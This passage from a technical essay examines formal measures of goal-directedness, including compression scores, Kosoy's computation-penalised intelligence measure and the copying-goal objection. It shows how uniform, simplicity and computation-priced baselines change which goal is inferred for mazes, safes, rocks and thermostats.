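An observer could also measure how far behaviour compresses without inferring a goal. Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, propose this for a passive observer who receives a sequence S of sensor readings. Any directedness should leave some pattern in S, and any pattern makes S more compressible. They therefore define apparent goal-directedness as l(S) − Z(S), the length of S minus its length after compression by an ordinary program such as gzip.

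By this measure, a ball flying through the air is highly goal-directed, because the equations of motion compress its path. Biehl and Polani exclude the ball with a second requirement, apparent action. An action seems to occur when an observer has the same reading and the same memory state on different occasions, but gets different readings next. An observer who remembers the ball's previous position can predict its next one, so the ball never seems to act. A particle jostled by molecules seems to act all the time, but its path can hardly be compressed. A thief trying combinations on a safe meets both requirements, because each new attempt starts from the same position and the thief never tries a combination twice.

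Compressibility alone is a poor test of whether a system has a goal, because it gives both false positives and false negatives. A policy of always turning left compresses very well but has no aim beyond turning left. The turns that lead through the maze have no pattern that gzip can use, although "reach the exit" accounts for most of them. Using that goal to shorten the description requires information about the maze, and gzip has only the list of lefts and rights.

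*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compresses policies using more structure, but still without goals. In many decision problems, the best action is the same across large regions of similar states, so a description of the boundaries between regions determines the whole policy. For example, a shop's policy might be to reorder whenever stock falls below 40. That one number replaces a table with an entry for every stock level. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, this is an efficient description of a device. It would be a stronger alternative to goals than their 24 situations, because one boundary can summarize many situations.

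### How much depends on the code

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests Kolmogorov complexity as one way to measure how complex an agent's goal is. Under this measure, an entity without a goal has no compressible pattern of purposeful behaviour, and the description length of its goal is effectively zero. Similarly, the constant goal in the maze example takes only two bits, the fewest of any goal there. But the paper uses goal length to rank agents, placing those with more complex goals at higher levels, while the net score subtracts that length from the bits the goal saves in describing the policy.

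Even an ideal code can recover only limited information about goals from behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) groups goals into classes that lead to the same policy, and shows that a system's actions reveal exactly as much about its goal as about the class its goal belongs to. If a hundred possible goals lead to only two behaviours, watching the system yields at most one bit. If those goals are equally likely and evenly divided between the two behaviours, the observer's uncertainty falls from 6.6 bits to 5.6. Any further preference among the 50 remaining goals has to come from the prior, which Kosoy bases on their description lengths.

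Two papers conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that measures of goal-directedness indicate only how well a formal model fits the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on arbitrary commitments, such as where to draw its boundary and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Orseau and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they call their own definition relative and their probabilities subjective.

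How much the result depends on the choice of code varies from case to case. For random movement, the device explanation beat the agent explanation by 2.5 nats, and a slightly different code for devices could easily reverse that result. A small change could also reorder goals with nearly equal net scores. It would take a very different code to make circling look like a search for balloons. To reduce this kind of dependence, Grünwald recommends codes less expressive than a general programming language.

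*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) gives a more theoretical reason for such restrictions. Kolmogorov's structure function shows how good a two-part description of a string can be when the model's length is limited. If any set of strings can serve as a model, this function is flat for practically every string that could occur in the physical world, so allowing longer models brings no improvement. The paper concludes that two-part codes are useful only when the models are restricted. Four balloons and 24 situations are severe restrictions. Kosoy's code is much freer, because a goal can be any program and the receiver can spend unlimited time working out which policies achieve it.

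## Why free computation removes the advantage

Kosoy uses a simplicity prior as the baseline so that easy habits, such as always turning left, don't count as achievements. But a simplicity prior that ignores computing time also makes expert planning look easy, because a program that plans perfectly can be very short. Sensible goals then lose most of their advantage over contrived ones.

### A short program for the best policy

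For any goal U and beliefs ζ, a program could go through all possible policies, calculate the expected utility of each, and follow the best. The program contains U, ζ and a search routine. The search routine is the same for every goal, so if it takes c bits, the whole program takes about K(U) + K(ζ) + c bits.

A simplicity prior therefore gives the best policy a probability of at least about 2^(−K(U) − K(ζ) − c). The best policy does at least as well on U as the observed policy π, so a random baseline policy does at least as well as π with at least this probability. The score is minus the logarithm of that probability, which means that

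g(π | U) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c.

Subtracting the length of the goal leaves a net score of at most K(ζ) + c. If the observer also subtracts the length of the beliefs, the net score is at most c. The copying goal and the constant goal have net scores just below zero, so no goal can score much more than c bits above them, however long and complicated the behaviour is.

In a longer version of the maze, 750 of the 1,000 junctions matter. Against a uniform baseline, a system that reaches the exit scores 750 bits, and the 8-bit exit goal has a net score of +742. Suppose the baseline is instead a simplicity prior over programs that can read a map of the maze. A program that searches the map for the exit might take 48 bits, 8 for the goal and 40 for the search routine. The score then can't exceed 48 bits, so the net score is at most +40, and this limit would be the same in a maze with a million junctions.

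If the baseline programs can't read the map, the score stays near 750, because a successful program must contain either the 750 correct turns or a map from which to work them out. The system's lead then comes mostly from its information about the maze and owes little to planning. The map takes about 1,550 bits to describe, roughly 750 for which branches lead on and 800 for which junctions matter. Subtracting those bits removes the lead and leaves a net score of around −800.

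An observer who already knows the system's beliefs might reasonably leave their complexity out of the score. But if an observer who has to infer the beliefs does the same, the robot that thinks any departure from its patternless table of doors will cut the power becomes a problem again. Its goal of keeping the power on is short, and under those beliefs only that exact table does well. Any patternless policy could get a high net score this way.

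The argument depends on a program being able to work out the best policy from U and ζ. A program can always do this in a finite maze by trying every possibility. Chess is also finite, so a program that contains the rules and builds the complete tree of possible games plays perfectly. It would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move, but its description length is only slightly greater than that of the rules.

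The limit also follows from the link with compression. When the baseline is a simplicity prior, a message that specifies the policy directly is about as long as the shortest program for the policy. A message that contains a goal, beliefs and any details of the policy they leave open is also a program for that policy, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program by more than a constant.

Kosoy ran into this problem in 2020 while trying to define when a policy is goal-directed. Changing the programming language changes description lengths by at most a constant, so Kosoy wanted the policy to be more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it, by a margin that could grow without limit. No such margin exists if complexity is measured by description length alone and a program can compute the best policy.

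### A measure with five prices

Kosoy's first repair was to penalise computation as well as length. The resulting measure, C, applies to policies, environments and reward functions that a machine with a finite number of internal states can compute. A program P outputs a circuit R, which then processes the inputs one at a time, updating the machine's state and producing an output at each step. For a policy, running P corresponds to training, and running R to using the trained system.

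| Resource | How C measures it |
|---|---|
| Description length | the length of P |
| Computation time | the size of R |
| Computation space | the depth of R, or the logarithm of the number of states if that is larger |
| Precomputation time | the time P takes to run |
| Precomputation space | the memory P needs |

C is a weighted sum of the five, using the logarithms of the two times. Kosoy suggests setting the weight on description length to 1 and allows some of the other weights to be zero. Because of the logarithm, searching through all strings of n bits, which takes about 2^n steps, adds roughly as much to C as writing n bits into the program. A planner can therefore no longer replace a long list of answers with a short search program without the search time adding to C.

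Suppose a safe opens for just one 100-bit number, the one that a fixed scrambling rule turns into 100 zeros, and that the only way to find this number is to try the possibilities. Let the beliefs about the safe cost 50 bits and the goal of opening it cost 8. A policy that opens the safe can contain the number, which costs 100 bits. Or it can contain the rule and the goal and search for the number, which costs 58 bits plus the price of the search. (These figures are invented and leave out small constants.)

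If computing time is free, the simplest successful policy takes 58 bits, the same as the beliefs and the goal together, so the difference is zero. If each doubling of computing time adds one bit, searching for the number takes 158 bits, and the simplest policy is the one that contains the number, at 100 bits. The difference is then 42 bits. For a 200-bit safe with a similar rule it would be 142 bits, so the advantage of the sensible goal again grows as the problem gets harder. If each doubling added only a tenth of a bit, the difference would be 10 bits for the first safe and 20 bits for the second.

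### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy defines a policy π as having goal-directed intelligence of at least g, for a positive g, if there are beliefs ζ and a goal U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

The left side is the complexity of a policy that performs as well as π. The inequality must hold for every such policy, so only the simplest one matters. On the right, C(U) is the complexity of the goal, including the computation it requires. The remaining term is a penalty for beliefs. It compares ζ with a standard prior, ζ₀, which gives each environment a probability proportional to 2^(−C), so environments with simpler descriptions are more probable.

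This g corresponds to the net score, not to the score also written g, because the penalties for the goal and the beliefs have already been subtracted. Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, it amounts to Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes, each weighted by 2^(−C).

The copying goal fails here for the same reason as before. Setting π′ = π gives

g ≤ C(π) − C(U) − D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ).

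Since C(U_π) is about C(π), the result is about zero or less. A policy has high goal-directed intelligence only if some goal has a much lower C than the policy and no policy with a low C achieves that goal as well.

Penalising computing time did little to rule out the copying goal in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which compares the total complexity of each planner-goal pair. Kosoy compares the complexity of a goal with the difficulty of achieving it. The copying goal already scored near zero on this comparison, so the penalty doesn't lower its score, but it does let other goals score higher.

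### How much a belief costs

The penalty D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode environments drawn from ζ₀ using a code designed for ζ. If ζ₀ gives two possible environments equal probability, the penalty is about 0.2 bits for beliefs of 75 and 25 percent, and about 4 bits for beliefs of 99.9 and 0.1 percent. The penalty for complete certainty is infinite, because a code designed for it has no codeword for the other environment. Kosoy wanted this feature, which rules out dogmatic beliefs.

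One reader worried that the charge would be infinite for ordinary beliefs. Kosoy answered that ζ stands for what the system expects to observe after each history, and that different mixtures of hypotheses can lead to the same expectations. The definition uses the mixture with the smallest charge.

Kosoy concluded that nobody can cheat by encoding the policy in the goal or in the beliefs. That is right for the goal, but the penalty on beliefs appears too small to prevent it. Suppose the hallway robot is 99.9999 percent sure of the contrived story in which only its own patternless choices lead to the charger, and assigns the remaining millionth of its probability to ζ₀. Its beliefs then give every environment at least a millionth of the probability that ζ₀ does, so the divergence is at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, even though describing the story takes about 2,000 bits because it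 contains the whole table of doors.

Under these beliefs, no other table does as well. If each of the 1,024 colour sequences is equally likely, changing a single entry loses the robot at least about a thousandth of a visit to the charger on average, and it could gain at most ten visits times a millionth in the other environments. So every policy that does as well takes about 2,000 bits to specify, while the beliefs take 20 and the goal of reaching the charger only a few more, which means a table of random lefts and rights would count as highly intelligent.

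If the two priors were in the opposite order, D_KL(ζ ‖ ζ₀), the penalty would be roughly the full description length of the story, but it would no longer rule out certainty. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy instead penalizes beliefs by their description length, which also closes the gap.

### The wrapper objection

A reader of the 2020 proposal thought the copying goal might still defeat it. Such a goal is a short wrapper around the policy and adds very little length or computing time, so every policy seems to optimise some reward function of this kind.

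Kosoy replied that a goal explains a policy only if its description is much shorter than the policy's. A description only slightly longer than the policy's is therefore still far too long.

The reader then asked how that could ever happen. They argued that any trick for compressing the reward function would also compress the policy, so the policy's description could never be much longer than the goal's. Kosoy agreed that this holds for the wrapped reward function but said that it doesn't hold for others, and that the definition prefers those others for this reason.

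The reader and Kosoy both have a point. A program can easily recover a policy from its copying goal, because at each step it only has to check which action earns the reward. To recover the right number from the goal of opening the safe, it has to search through 2^100 possibilities. If the computation needed for searching didn't count, the reader's claim would hold whenever a program can compute the best policy, provided the complexity of the beliefs is added to that of the goal. So Kosoy's answer depends entirely on counting computation, or on goals and beliefs for which no program can find the best policy.

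### Beliefs that no program can compute

Kosoy soon noticed that a definition without any prices could use this second possibility. In the unbounded version, description length K replaces C, and ζ₀ is Solomonoff's prior over environments:

K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g.

Each environment in Solomonoff's prior is computable, but no program can calculate the prior itself, partly because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. The collapse argument therefore fails for an agent with this prior, because no program can carry out the short instruction "find the best policy".

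If no computable policy does as well as π, then π's intelligence is infinite, and Kosoy calls it perfectly goal-directed. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, this is true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which maximises expected utility under Solomonoff's prior. Changing the universal computer used in Kosoy's definitions changes a policy's measured intelligence by at most a constant. An older measure of intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter based on a policy's expected utility under Solomonoff's prior, lacks this stability. For some choices of computer, the agent it ranks as most intelligent repeats one action forever, to avoid the risk that any other action would lead to an inescapable hell.

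A computable agent can't have infinite intelligence in this sense, because it is itself one of the agents that do at least as well as it does. Its intelligence is at most about its own description length, as in the 2023 version. Kosoy interprets the measure as the number of bits in an agent's description that contribute to its agency.

Some very capable agents have short descriptions, as a commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out. One example is a computable approximation to AIXI that computes more and makes better decisions as a setting n increases. Its program contains the goal, a general planning routine and n. A fast-growing function, such as the Ackermann function, can specify a huge n in a few bits. If the planning routine takes 500 bits, the goal 100 and the instructions for n another 10, the program is 610 bits long, so the agent's measure on its own goal can't be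 much above 510. Giving it vastly more computing power might add two or three bits.

The commenter offered this as a heuristic argument, not a proof, because some other goal might give the agent a higher measure. But the limit of about 610 bits also applies to any other goal. Kosoy replied that this point was important and familiar, and that it was the reason to expect the unbounded version to be only a toy model. A realistic version would use a measure that includes computation, such as C.

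The same difficulty came up for agents with finitely many internal states. Describing an agent with n states takes on the order of n log n bits, because its table must name the next state for each combination of state and observation. Whether the measure of such agents can grow in proportion to n is an open problem. One commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposed a program that tries every machine up to a given size and imitates the best one. If the program worked, its short description would put a much lower limit on the measure, as in the collapse argument.

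The commenter saw that this fails because a program can't always determine which of two real-valued utilities is larger, and suggested allowing only goals whose utilities a program can always compare. Kosoy gave a more basic reason: a program can't calculate how well each machine does under Solomonoff's prior. It could approximate the answer using some digits of Chaitin's constant, a number that encodes which programs stop, but including those digits would make the program longer.

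Kosoy also rejected the suggested restriction. As Kosoy understood it, utility could then depend on only a finite number of steps, which rules out even ordinary discounting of future rewards. A finite table could describe the best policy for such a goal, and this would put an upper limit on the measure. For the robot with ten mornings, the limit would be about 2,046 bits, whatever the robot believed.

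The unbounded version therefore avoids the collapse in theory, but only by comparing real agents with a standard that no physical system could meet. The version with prices seems more relevant to people and machines, which have limited computation. However, its result depends on the prices, and Kosoy listed the difficulty of computing an agent's intelligence from its program as an open problem. Kosoy also does not regard C as final. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that adding resource limits to ordinary programs does not work well, and hopes for a different descriptive language in which anything that can be described briefly is also feasible to plan with.

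### When everything looks like an agent

Orseau and colleagues found both the collapse and its opposite when they compared agents with devices. If Solomonoff's prior sets the weights for devices, one of those devices is an interpreter that takes a goal, works out the best actions and performs them. Any agent can therefore be described as a device, and this description is longer than the agent's own by at most the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed about 1,000 bits, however much behaviour the observer sees.

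One proposal is to replace Solomonoff's prior for devices with a speed prior, which also gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. The interpreter would then lose weight because it has to do all the planning. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) examines two such priors. One takes exponential time to compute and the other doubly exponential time, so neither is practical for long sequences. But when a fast program generated the data, the slower one predicts nearly as well as Solomonoff's prior, with a guarantee that is worse only by a logarithmic factor.

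The speed prior creates the opposite problem, because in this framework the formula for an agent's probability uses the best actions for a goal without counting the computation needed to find them. If every device can also be described as an agent, everything may look like an agent.

Suppose a device has a 100-bit program that runs for 2^30 steps. The speed prior adds one bit for each doubling of running time, so the device explanation totals 130 bits. A copying goal for the same behaviour might take 110 bits, with nothing added for the agent's running time. The agent explanation then wins by 20 bits, ignoring the few bits that an agent's error rate adds. The device has no aim beyond following its program, and the agent explanation wins only because the agent's computation isn't counted.

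Orseau and colleagues propose a compensating penalty on agents, for example giving a goal u of length ℓ(u) a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). Each bit of a goal then counts twice, so the copying goal counts as 220 bits, 90 more than the device. A 40-bit goal such as winning at Go would count as 80 bits, still far fewer than the long list of weights in AlphaGo's network.

This correction looks arbitrary, since nothing in the argument leads to a factor of two and Orseau and colleagues offer it only as an example. If the 100-bit device ran for 2^150 steps, its total would be 250 bits and the copying goal would again be preferred. The 130-bit device would now be preferred to a sensible 80-bit goal, even though the goal's description is much shorter. Kosoy's C deals with the copying goal more directly, by penalising computation in goals at the same rate as in policies. A copying goal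 has to run the policy to reward it, so its penalty includes the policy's running time as well as its length.

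## How the choice of baseline changes the inferred goal

The score compares a system's policy with random policies, but the formula doesn't specify how to draw them. *PreDCA* describes the baseline ξ only as the set of policies an agent could have followed, without giving their probabilities. Yudkowsky left the same choice open in *Measuring Optimization Power*, which requires some measure on the space of outcomes and suggests counting them when there are finitely many. Kosoy recommends a simplicity prior. Observers who choose different baselines can infer different goals from the same behaviour.

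### A policy that always turns left

Suppose that the exit of the maze with twenty junctions happens to lie at the end of 20 left turns, and that the observed policy always turns left. The goal "turn left each time" takes 6 bits to describe. The table compares a uniform baseline with a simplicity prior that gives the policy "always left" a weight of 2^(−4). (These invented figures assume a terser language than before, when the same policy took 6 bits and its copying goal took 10.)

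| Goal | Length (bits) | Uniform: score | Uniform: net | Simplicity: score | Simplicity: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left each time | 6 | 20 | +14 | 4 | −2 |
| Reach the exit | 8 | 15 | +7 | at most 4 | at most −4 |
| Constant goal | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Under the uniform baseline, a trivial rule looks like a strong agent because the goal of turning left is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as probable as the constant goal. Under the simplicity baseline, the two goals are equally probable, so the observer has no reason to think the system wants to turn left.

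The exit goal is 512 times as probable as the constant goal under the uniform baseline, but at most a quarter as probable under the simplicity baseline. The policy "always left" reaches the exit and has probability 1/16 under the simplicity baseline, so reaching the exit is not very unlikely there.

The simplicity baseline seems closer to common sense. If a machine can only turn left and happens to get out of the maze, that is hardly evidence that it wanted to get out. But a clever system might have studied the map and noticed that always turning left was enough. Its policy in this maze would be identical to that of the machine that can only turn left, so no baseline could distinguish them. The observer would need to know what each system does in other mazes.

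### When the price of computation matters

A third option is a simplicity prior that also penalizes computing time, as Kosoy's measure C does. The next table gives net scores for the intended goal in three of the examples so far, assuming a penalty of one bit for each doubling of running time.

| Behaviour | Uniform | Simplicity | Simplicity with priced computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turning left at 20 junctions | +14 | −2 | about −2 |
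| Finding the exit past 1,000 junctions | +742 | at most +40 | at most about +41 |
| Opening the safe with a 100-bit number | +42 | about 0 | +42 |

The figures for the long maze assume that baseline programs can read the map, and those for the safe also subtract 50 bits for the system's beliefs.

Counting computation makes a large difference for the safe and almost none for the maze. A program that plans a route through the maze has to look at both branches of 1,000 junctions, which takes roughly 2,000 steps and adds about 11 bits to the program's 48. But the goal also gains about 10 bits, because checking whether a list of turns leads to the exit takes about 1,000 steps. The two additions nearly cancel. For the safe, checking a number takes one try, while finding the right one takes up to 2¹⁰⁰. Counting computation in the baseline therefore increases the credit for planning only when a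 good policy is much harder to find than to recognise.

The observer also has to choose the penalties on computational resources. In the 2020 notes that introduced C, Kosoy suggested that raising these penalties can lower a policy's measured intelligence by no more than a constant. An agent that looks very intelligent under low penalties would then still look intelligent under high ones. The constant presumably depends on the goal, since raising the penalties also raises the penalty for evaluating the goal. For a single computational resource, Kosoy also proposed using the penalty itself as a measure, ranking policies by the lowest penalty at which no finite machine can match them.

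### Counting what the system could have done

A uniform baseline also needs a list of the possible policies. The hallway robot goes left on green and right on red for ten mornings, and either colour can appear on any morning. Suppose its goal of reaching the charger takes 12 bits to describe.

The net score changes with the baseline even when the robot's behaviour and goal stay the same. If baseline policies can depend only on today's lamp colour, there are four. One does as well as the robot's, so the score is 2 and the net score is −10. If policies can also vary with the day, there are 2²⁰, and the net score is +8. If they can depend on every colour shown so far, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶, and the net score is +2,034.

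The time horizon has a similar effect. Over twenty mornings instead of ten, the last of these baselines would give a score of 2,097,150 bits. Discounting later rewards wouldn't prevent this, because the score depends only on how many policies do at least as well. A policy with one wrong entry for the last morning does worse, even if the mistake reduces the reward by only a millionth of a visit to the charger. For the policy that always turns left, the uniform net score is the number of junctions minus 6, so it rises to +994 in a maze with 1,000 junctions. Under a simplicity baseline, the net score stays close to −2 because the rule is equally short for a maze of any length.

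The score also depends on how the actions are labelled. If an engineer records "right, slowly" and "right, quickly" as separate actions, a uniform baseline turns left a third of the time, and the score for 20 left turns rises from 20 to 31.7. If the engineer splits "left" instead, and the goal accepts either speed, the score falls from 20 to 11.7.

A reader of *Meaning and Agency*, an essay on how one agent comes to regard another as an agent, raised a more realistic version of this problem. A child may struggle to pick up an object, but an adult who had to choose joint angles, muscle forces or the timing of individual nerve signals would probably do even worse. Random nerve signals would almost never produce a grasp, so a uniform baseline over them would give even a clumsy child a very high score. A baseline over two options, "reach" and "don't reach", would give the same child a score of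 about one bit.

Impossible actions can also inflate the score. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list of outcomes with one entry in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. Anything that ranks the first entry highest then looks like an extremely strong optimizer. In the original maze, adding the option "walk through the wall" at every junction, with failure as the result, would raise the score for reaching the exit from 15 to 26.7. Some of that credit may be fair if the system could have walked into walls and knew not to, but it is clearly unfair if the system had no way of trying.

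A simplicity baseline is much less sensitive to these choices. A program that turns "go left" into motor commands needs a translation routine, but the routine adds to the program's length only once, whereas the uniform baseline counts every command at every step. Unused or duplicated actions also have little effect on a simplicity baseline, as long as a short program can avoid or combine them.

### Changing the programming language

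A simplicity baseline depends on the programming language. Kosoy's 2020 measure changes by at most a constant between universal computers, which is more reassuring the further the leading goal is ahead of the others.

If the interpreters between two languages are 1,000 bits long in each direction, changing the language can shift the difference in length between two goals by up to 2,000 bits. It can also shift the difference between their scores by up to 2,000 bits, because no policy's weight changes by more than a factor of 2^1,000. The gap between their net scores can therefore change by up to 4,000 bits. A lead of 10,000 bits would survive this change, but the leads in the tables above are all small enough that it could reverse them.

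That is a worst case, and ordinary languages would rarely differ so much. But for very simple policies, a difference of a few bits is enough to change the inferred goal. If another language gave "always left" a weight of 2^(−10) and left the goals' lengths unchanged, the goal of turning left would have a net score of +4 and be 64 times as probable as the constant goal. Simplicity baselines in general have this problem because most of their probability lies on the shortest programs, where a difference of a few bits between languages matters most.

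Observing more behaviour helps only if the lead can keep growing. If the observer doesn't count computation and subtracts the length of the beliefs, the lead stays small enough for a change of language to cancel, however long the observer watches. If the observer counts computation, the lead can exceed any constant. It is 42 bits for the safe with a 100-bit number and would be 9,942 bits for one with a 10,000-bit number.

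Even so, a change limited to a constant is better than the instability of Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that their measure is unbiased only if one restricts the universal machines it may use. Hibbard also proved a "no free lunch" result for a version with finite state machines. Such results typically show that no method beats any other when all possible problems are weighted equally, so equal weighting doesn't remove the need to choose.

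### Agency relative to a frame of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues, argues that every measurement of agency requires choices like these. In the paper, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on something the observer has to decide beforehand. A reference frame is the set of these decisions.

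The boundary around a person using a stick can include or exclude the stick. The boundary around a learning program can include its whole neural network and random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Whether a system causes its own actions can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if adaptation means any change in output, but fixed if adaptation requires a change in the rule.

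Abel and colleagues use the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. One can describe this as its goal. Like the policy that always turns left, the thermostat looks like a strong agent against a uniform baseline over a long enough run, but a simplicity baseline gives no reason to assign it that goal. Abel and colleagues treat Occam's razor and maximum entropy (a standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning) as extra principles that an observer adds to exclude such goals, and a baseline is another principle of this kind.

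Abel and colleagues are right that the observer has to choose something, since the hallway robot scores 2 or 2,046 bits depending on which policies one counts. Their claim that the choice is arbitrary is harder to defend. Two observers with simplicity baselines in different languages disagree by a bounded amount, however much behaviour they see. But an observer with a uniform baseline and one with a simplicity baseline disagree about the left-turning policy by 16 bits at 20 junctions and by about 996 bits at 1,000. This disagreement grows without limit, so they need a reason to prefer one baseline. One such reason is that a stuck switch shouldn't count as highly purposeful. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though they mention Dennett's test of usefulness as a candidate. They also acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of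 a frame nor a proof of their main claim.

### Removing the agent

Perhaps the most natural baseline is what would have happened without the system. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter describes a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot has achieved 11 bits of optimization. An experimenter could estimate this by setting up the same messy room with and without the robot.

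A different commenter in the same discussion argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but saying how much harder requires already knowing how likely a taco is in each place. *Meaning and Agency* raises a related difficulty. To imagine a driver's route to the airport without the driver's skill, an observer has to forget that the driver is an agent while keeping everything else they know about the city. The essay suggests that any general procedure for this would probably need an "agency detector", which the baseline was supposed to help build.

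Kosoy's score partly avoids the problem, because it keeps the system's boundary and replaces only the policy inside it. But the observer still has to draw the boundary and decide which policies to substitute. One possible baseline is typical human behaviour, which a commenter on the essay uses to judge how competent a friend is. This baseline works well for comparing people, but it would fail as a test for goals, because a child who does most things worse than a typical adult would score close to zero on them, although children clearly pursue goals.

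### The best case for each baseline

The uniform baseline is the easiest to calculate and check. It doesn't require a programming language or weights to be chosen for the policies, so two observers who agree on the list of policies will get the same score. It works well when the alternatives are equally likely, as with lottery tickets, or when the question is whether a machine does better than one that presses buttons at random. The list should be short and coarse, and the observer should separately rule out simple habits.

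The simplicity baseline is better at preventing us from inferring goals where there are none. A large positive net score means that no very short program does as well, so a reflex or a stuck switch can't explain the behaviour. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that Kolmogorov complexity also has the advantage of being a property of the world rather than of the observer's uncertainty, since an ice cube is simpler to describe than the same amount of liquid water. Complexity still depends on the choice of language, but it is less arbitrary than a list of actions that an engineer happened to write down. The drawback is that planning adds little to the score under this baseline.

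Penalizing policies for the computation they use corrects that. This baseline seems the best choice in principle for people and machines, which need a great deal of computation to search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. It is also the hardest to apply, because the observer has to decide how heavily to penalize computation and then estimate how much every rival policy would need.

No baseline is best in every respect, but an observer can check whether a conclusion still holds under a different one. For the patternless route through the original maze, the conclusion that the goal is to reach the exit still holds. The exit goal has a net score of +7 under the uniform baseline and does about as well or better under a simplicity baseline, because no program much shorter than 15 bits makes all fifteen necessary turns. The conclusion that the goal is to turn left each time depends on the choice of baseline.

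## Test cases: a rock, a thermostat, an idle agent and a human

The earlier maze and safe examples were designed to have clear answers. A rock, a thermostat, an idle agent and a human are less clear-cut, but most readers already have an opinion about what each one wants, so these cases show how well the net score agrees with ordinary judgement. All the description lengths below are invented.

### A rock

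If a rock on a hillside has no alternative to what it does, its list of policies has one entry. A random baseline policy is then always the rock's own policy and does exactly as well on every goal. The probability in the definition of the score is therefore 1, so for every goal U the score is 0 and the net score is −K(U).

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions two goals someone could attribute to a rock: rolling down a hill, and convincing all observers that it is a rock. If the first takes 10 bits to describe and the second 25, their net scores are −10 and −25. The constant goal has a net score of −2, so it is 256 times as probable as the first and about eight million times as probable as the second. This agrees with the ordinary judgement that a rock doesn't want anything, since neither does an agent with the constant goal.

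The same calculation applies to Dennett's lectern. A lectern can't do anything else, so no goal can distinguish its policy from the alternatives. The score therefore gives a reason to reject the lectern's supposed goal, and unlike Dennett's reason, it doesn't depend on what the audience already knows.

The conclusion here depends mostly on the assumption that there are no alternatives, and it isn't always obvious when to make that assumption. Abel and colleagues give the example of a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The source of the action is the ball and its operator, even though one could describe falling as the wall's action. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues treat such judgements as part of the observer's frame of reference.

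An observer who treats a rock's path as a series of choices still gains little by giving the rock a goal. Orseau and colleagues borrow Dennett's example of a rock that follows a parabola as it falls. Saying that the rock "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it takes this path and not another, so it is easier to predict the path from Newton's laws.

The two-part code shows how much the goal leaves unexplained. Suppose the stone could have kept to its course or swerved at each of 20 moments, which gives about a million paths, and half of these end on the ground. Reaching the ground then scores 1 bit. If this goal takes 10 bits to state, the observer needs another 19 bits to pick out the parabola from the remaining half-million paths, for a total of 29 bits. Listing the stone's 20 "choices" directly would take only 20 bits, and stating Newton's law might take 15.

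Kosoy remarks in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. Every goal has a score of 0 for a rock, so goals are ranked only by the length of their programs. Changing the programming language can therefore rearrange the ranking completely, even if the observer holds the rock's beliefs fixed. Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be more stable under such a change for a system with a high measure of agency.

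### A thermostat

Suppose a thermostat reads the temperature in whole degrees from 12 to 27 and can turn the heating on or off. A policy specifies one of these two actions for each of the 16 readings, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies. The observed policy turns the heating on at the eight readings below 20 and off at the other eight. If every reading sometimes occurs, and the thermostat's action at each one is strictly better than the alternative for keeping the room close to 20 degrees, then no other policy does as well on that goal.

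Suppose the rule "heat below 20" takes 11 bits to describe and the goal "keep the room close to 20" takes 12. The copying goal takes 15 bits, four more than the rule.

| Goal | Length (bits) | Uniform: score | Uniform: net | Simplicity: score | Simplicity: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the room close to 20 | 12 | 16 | +4 | 11 | −1 |
| Copying goal | 15 | 16 | +1 | 11 | −4 |
| Constant goal | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
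| Keep the room far from 20 | 13 | 0 | −13 | 0 | −13 |

The temperature goal is 64 times as probable as the constant goal against a uniform baseline, but only twice as probable against a simplicity baseline. If the programming language made the rule two bits shorter, the simplicity baseline would make the constant goal more probable. A more precise sensor widens the gap between the results from the two baselines. With readings to a tenth of a degree, there are 160 entries, but the rule and the goal each need only about 3.3 more bits to state the threshold. The uniform net score rises to about +145, while the simplicity net score stays at −1.

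The simplicity baseline's inconclusive result for the thermostat fits Dennett's view of it. According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They explain that it is a borderline case because its reactive rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. In the table, the two differ by one bit.

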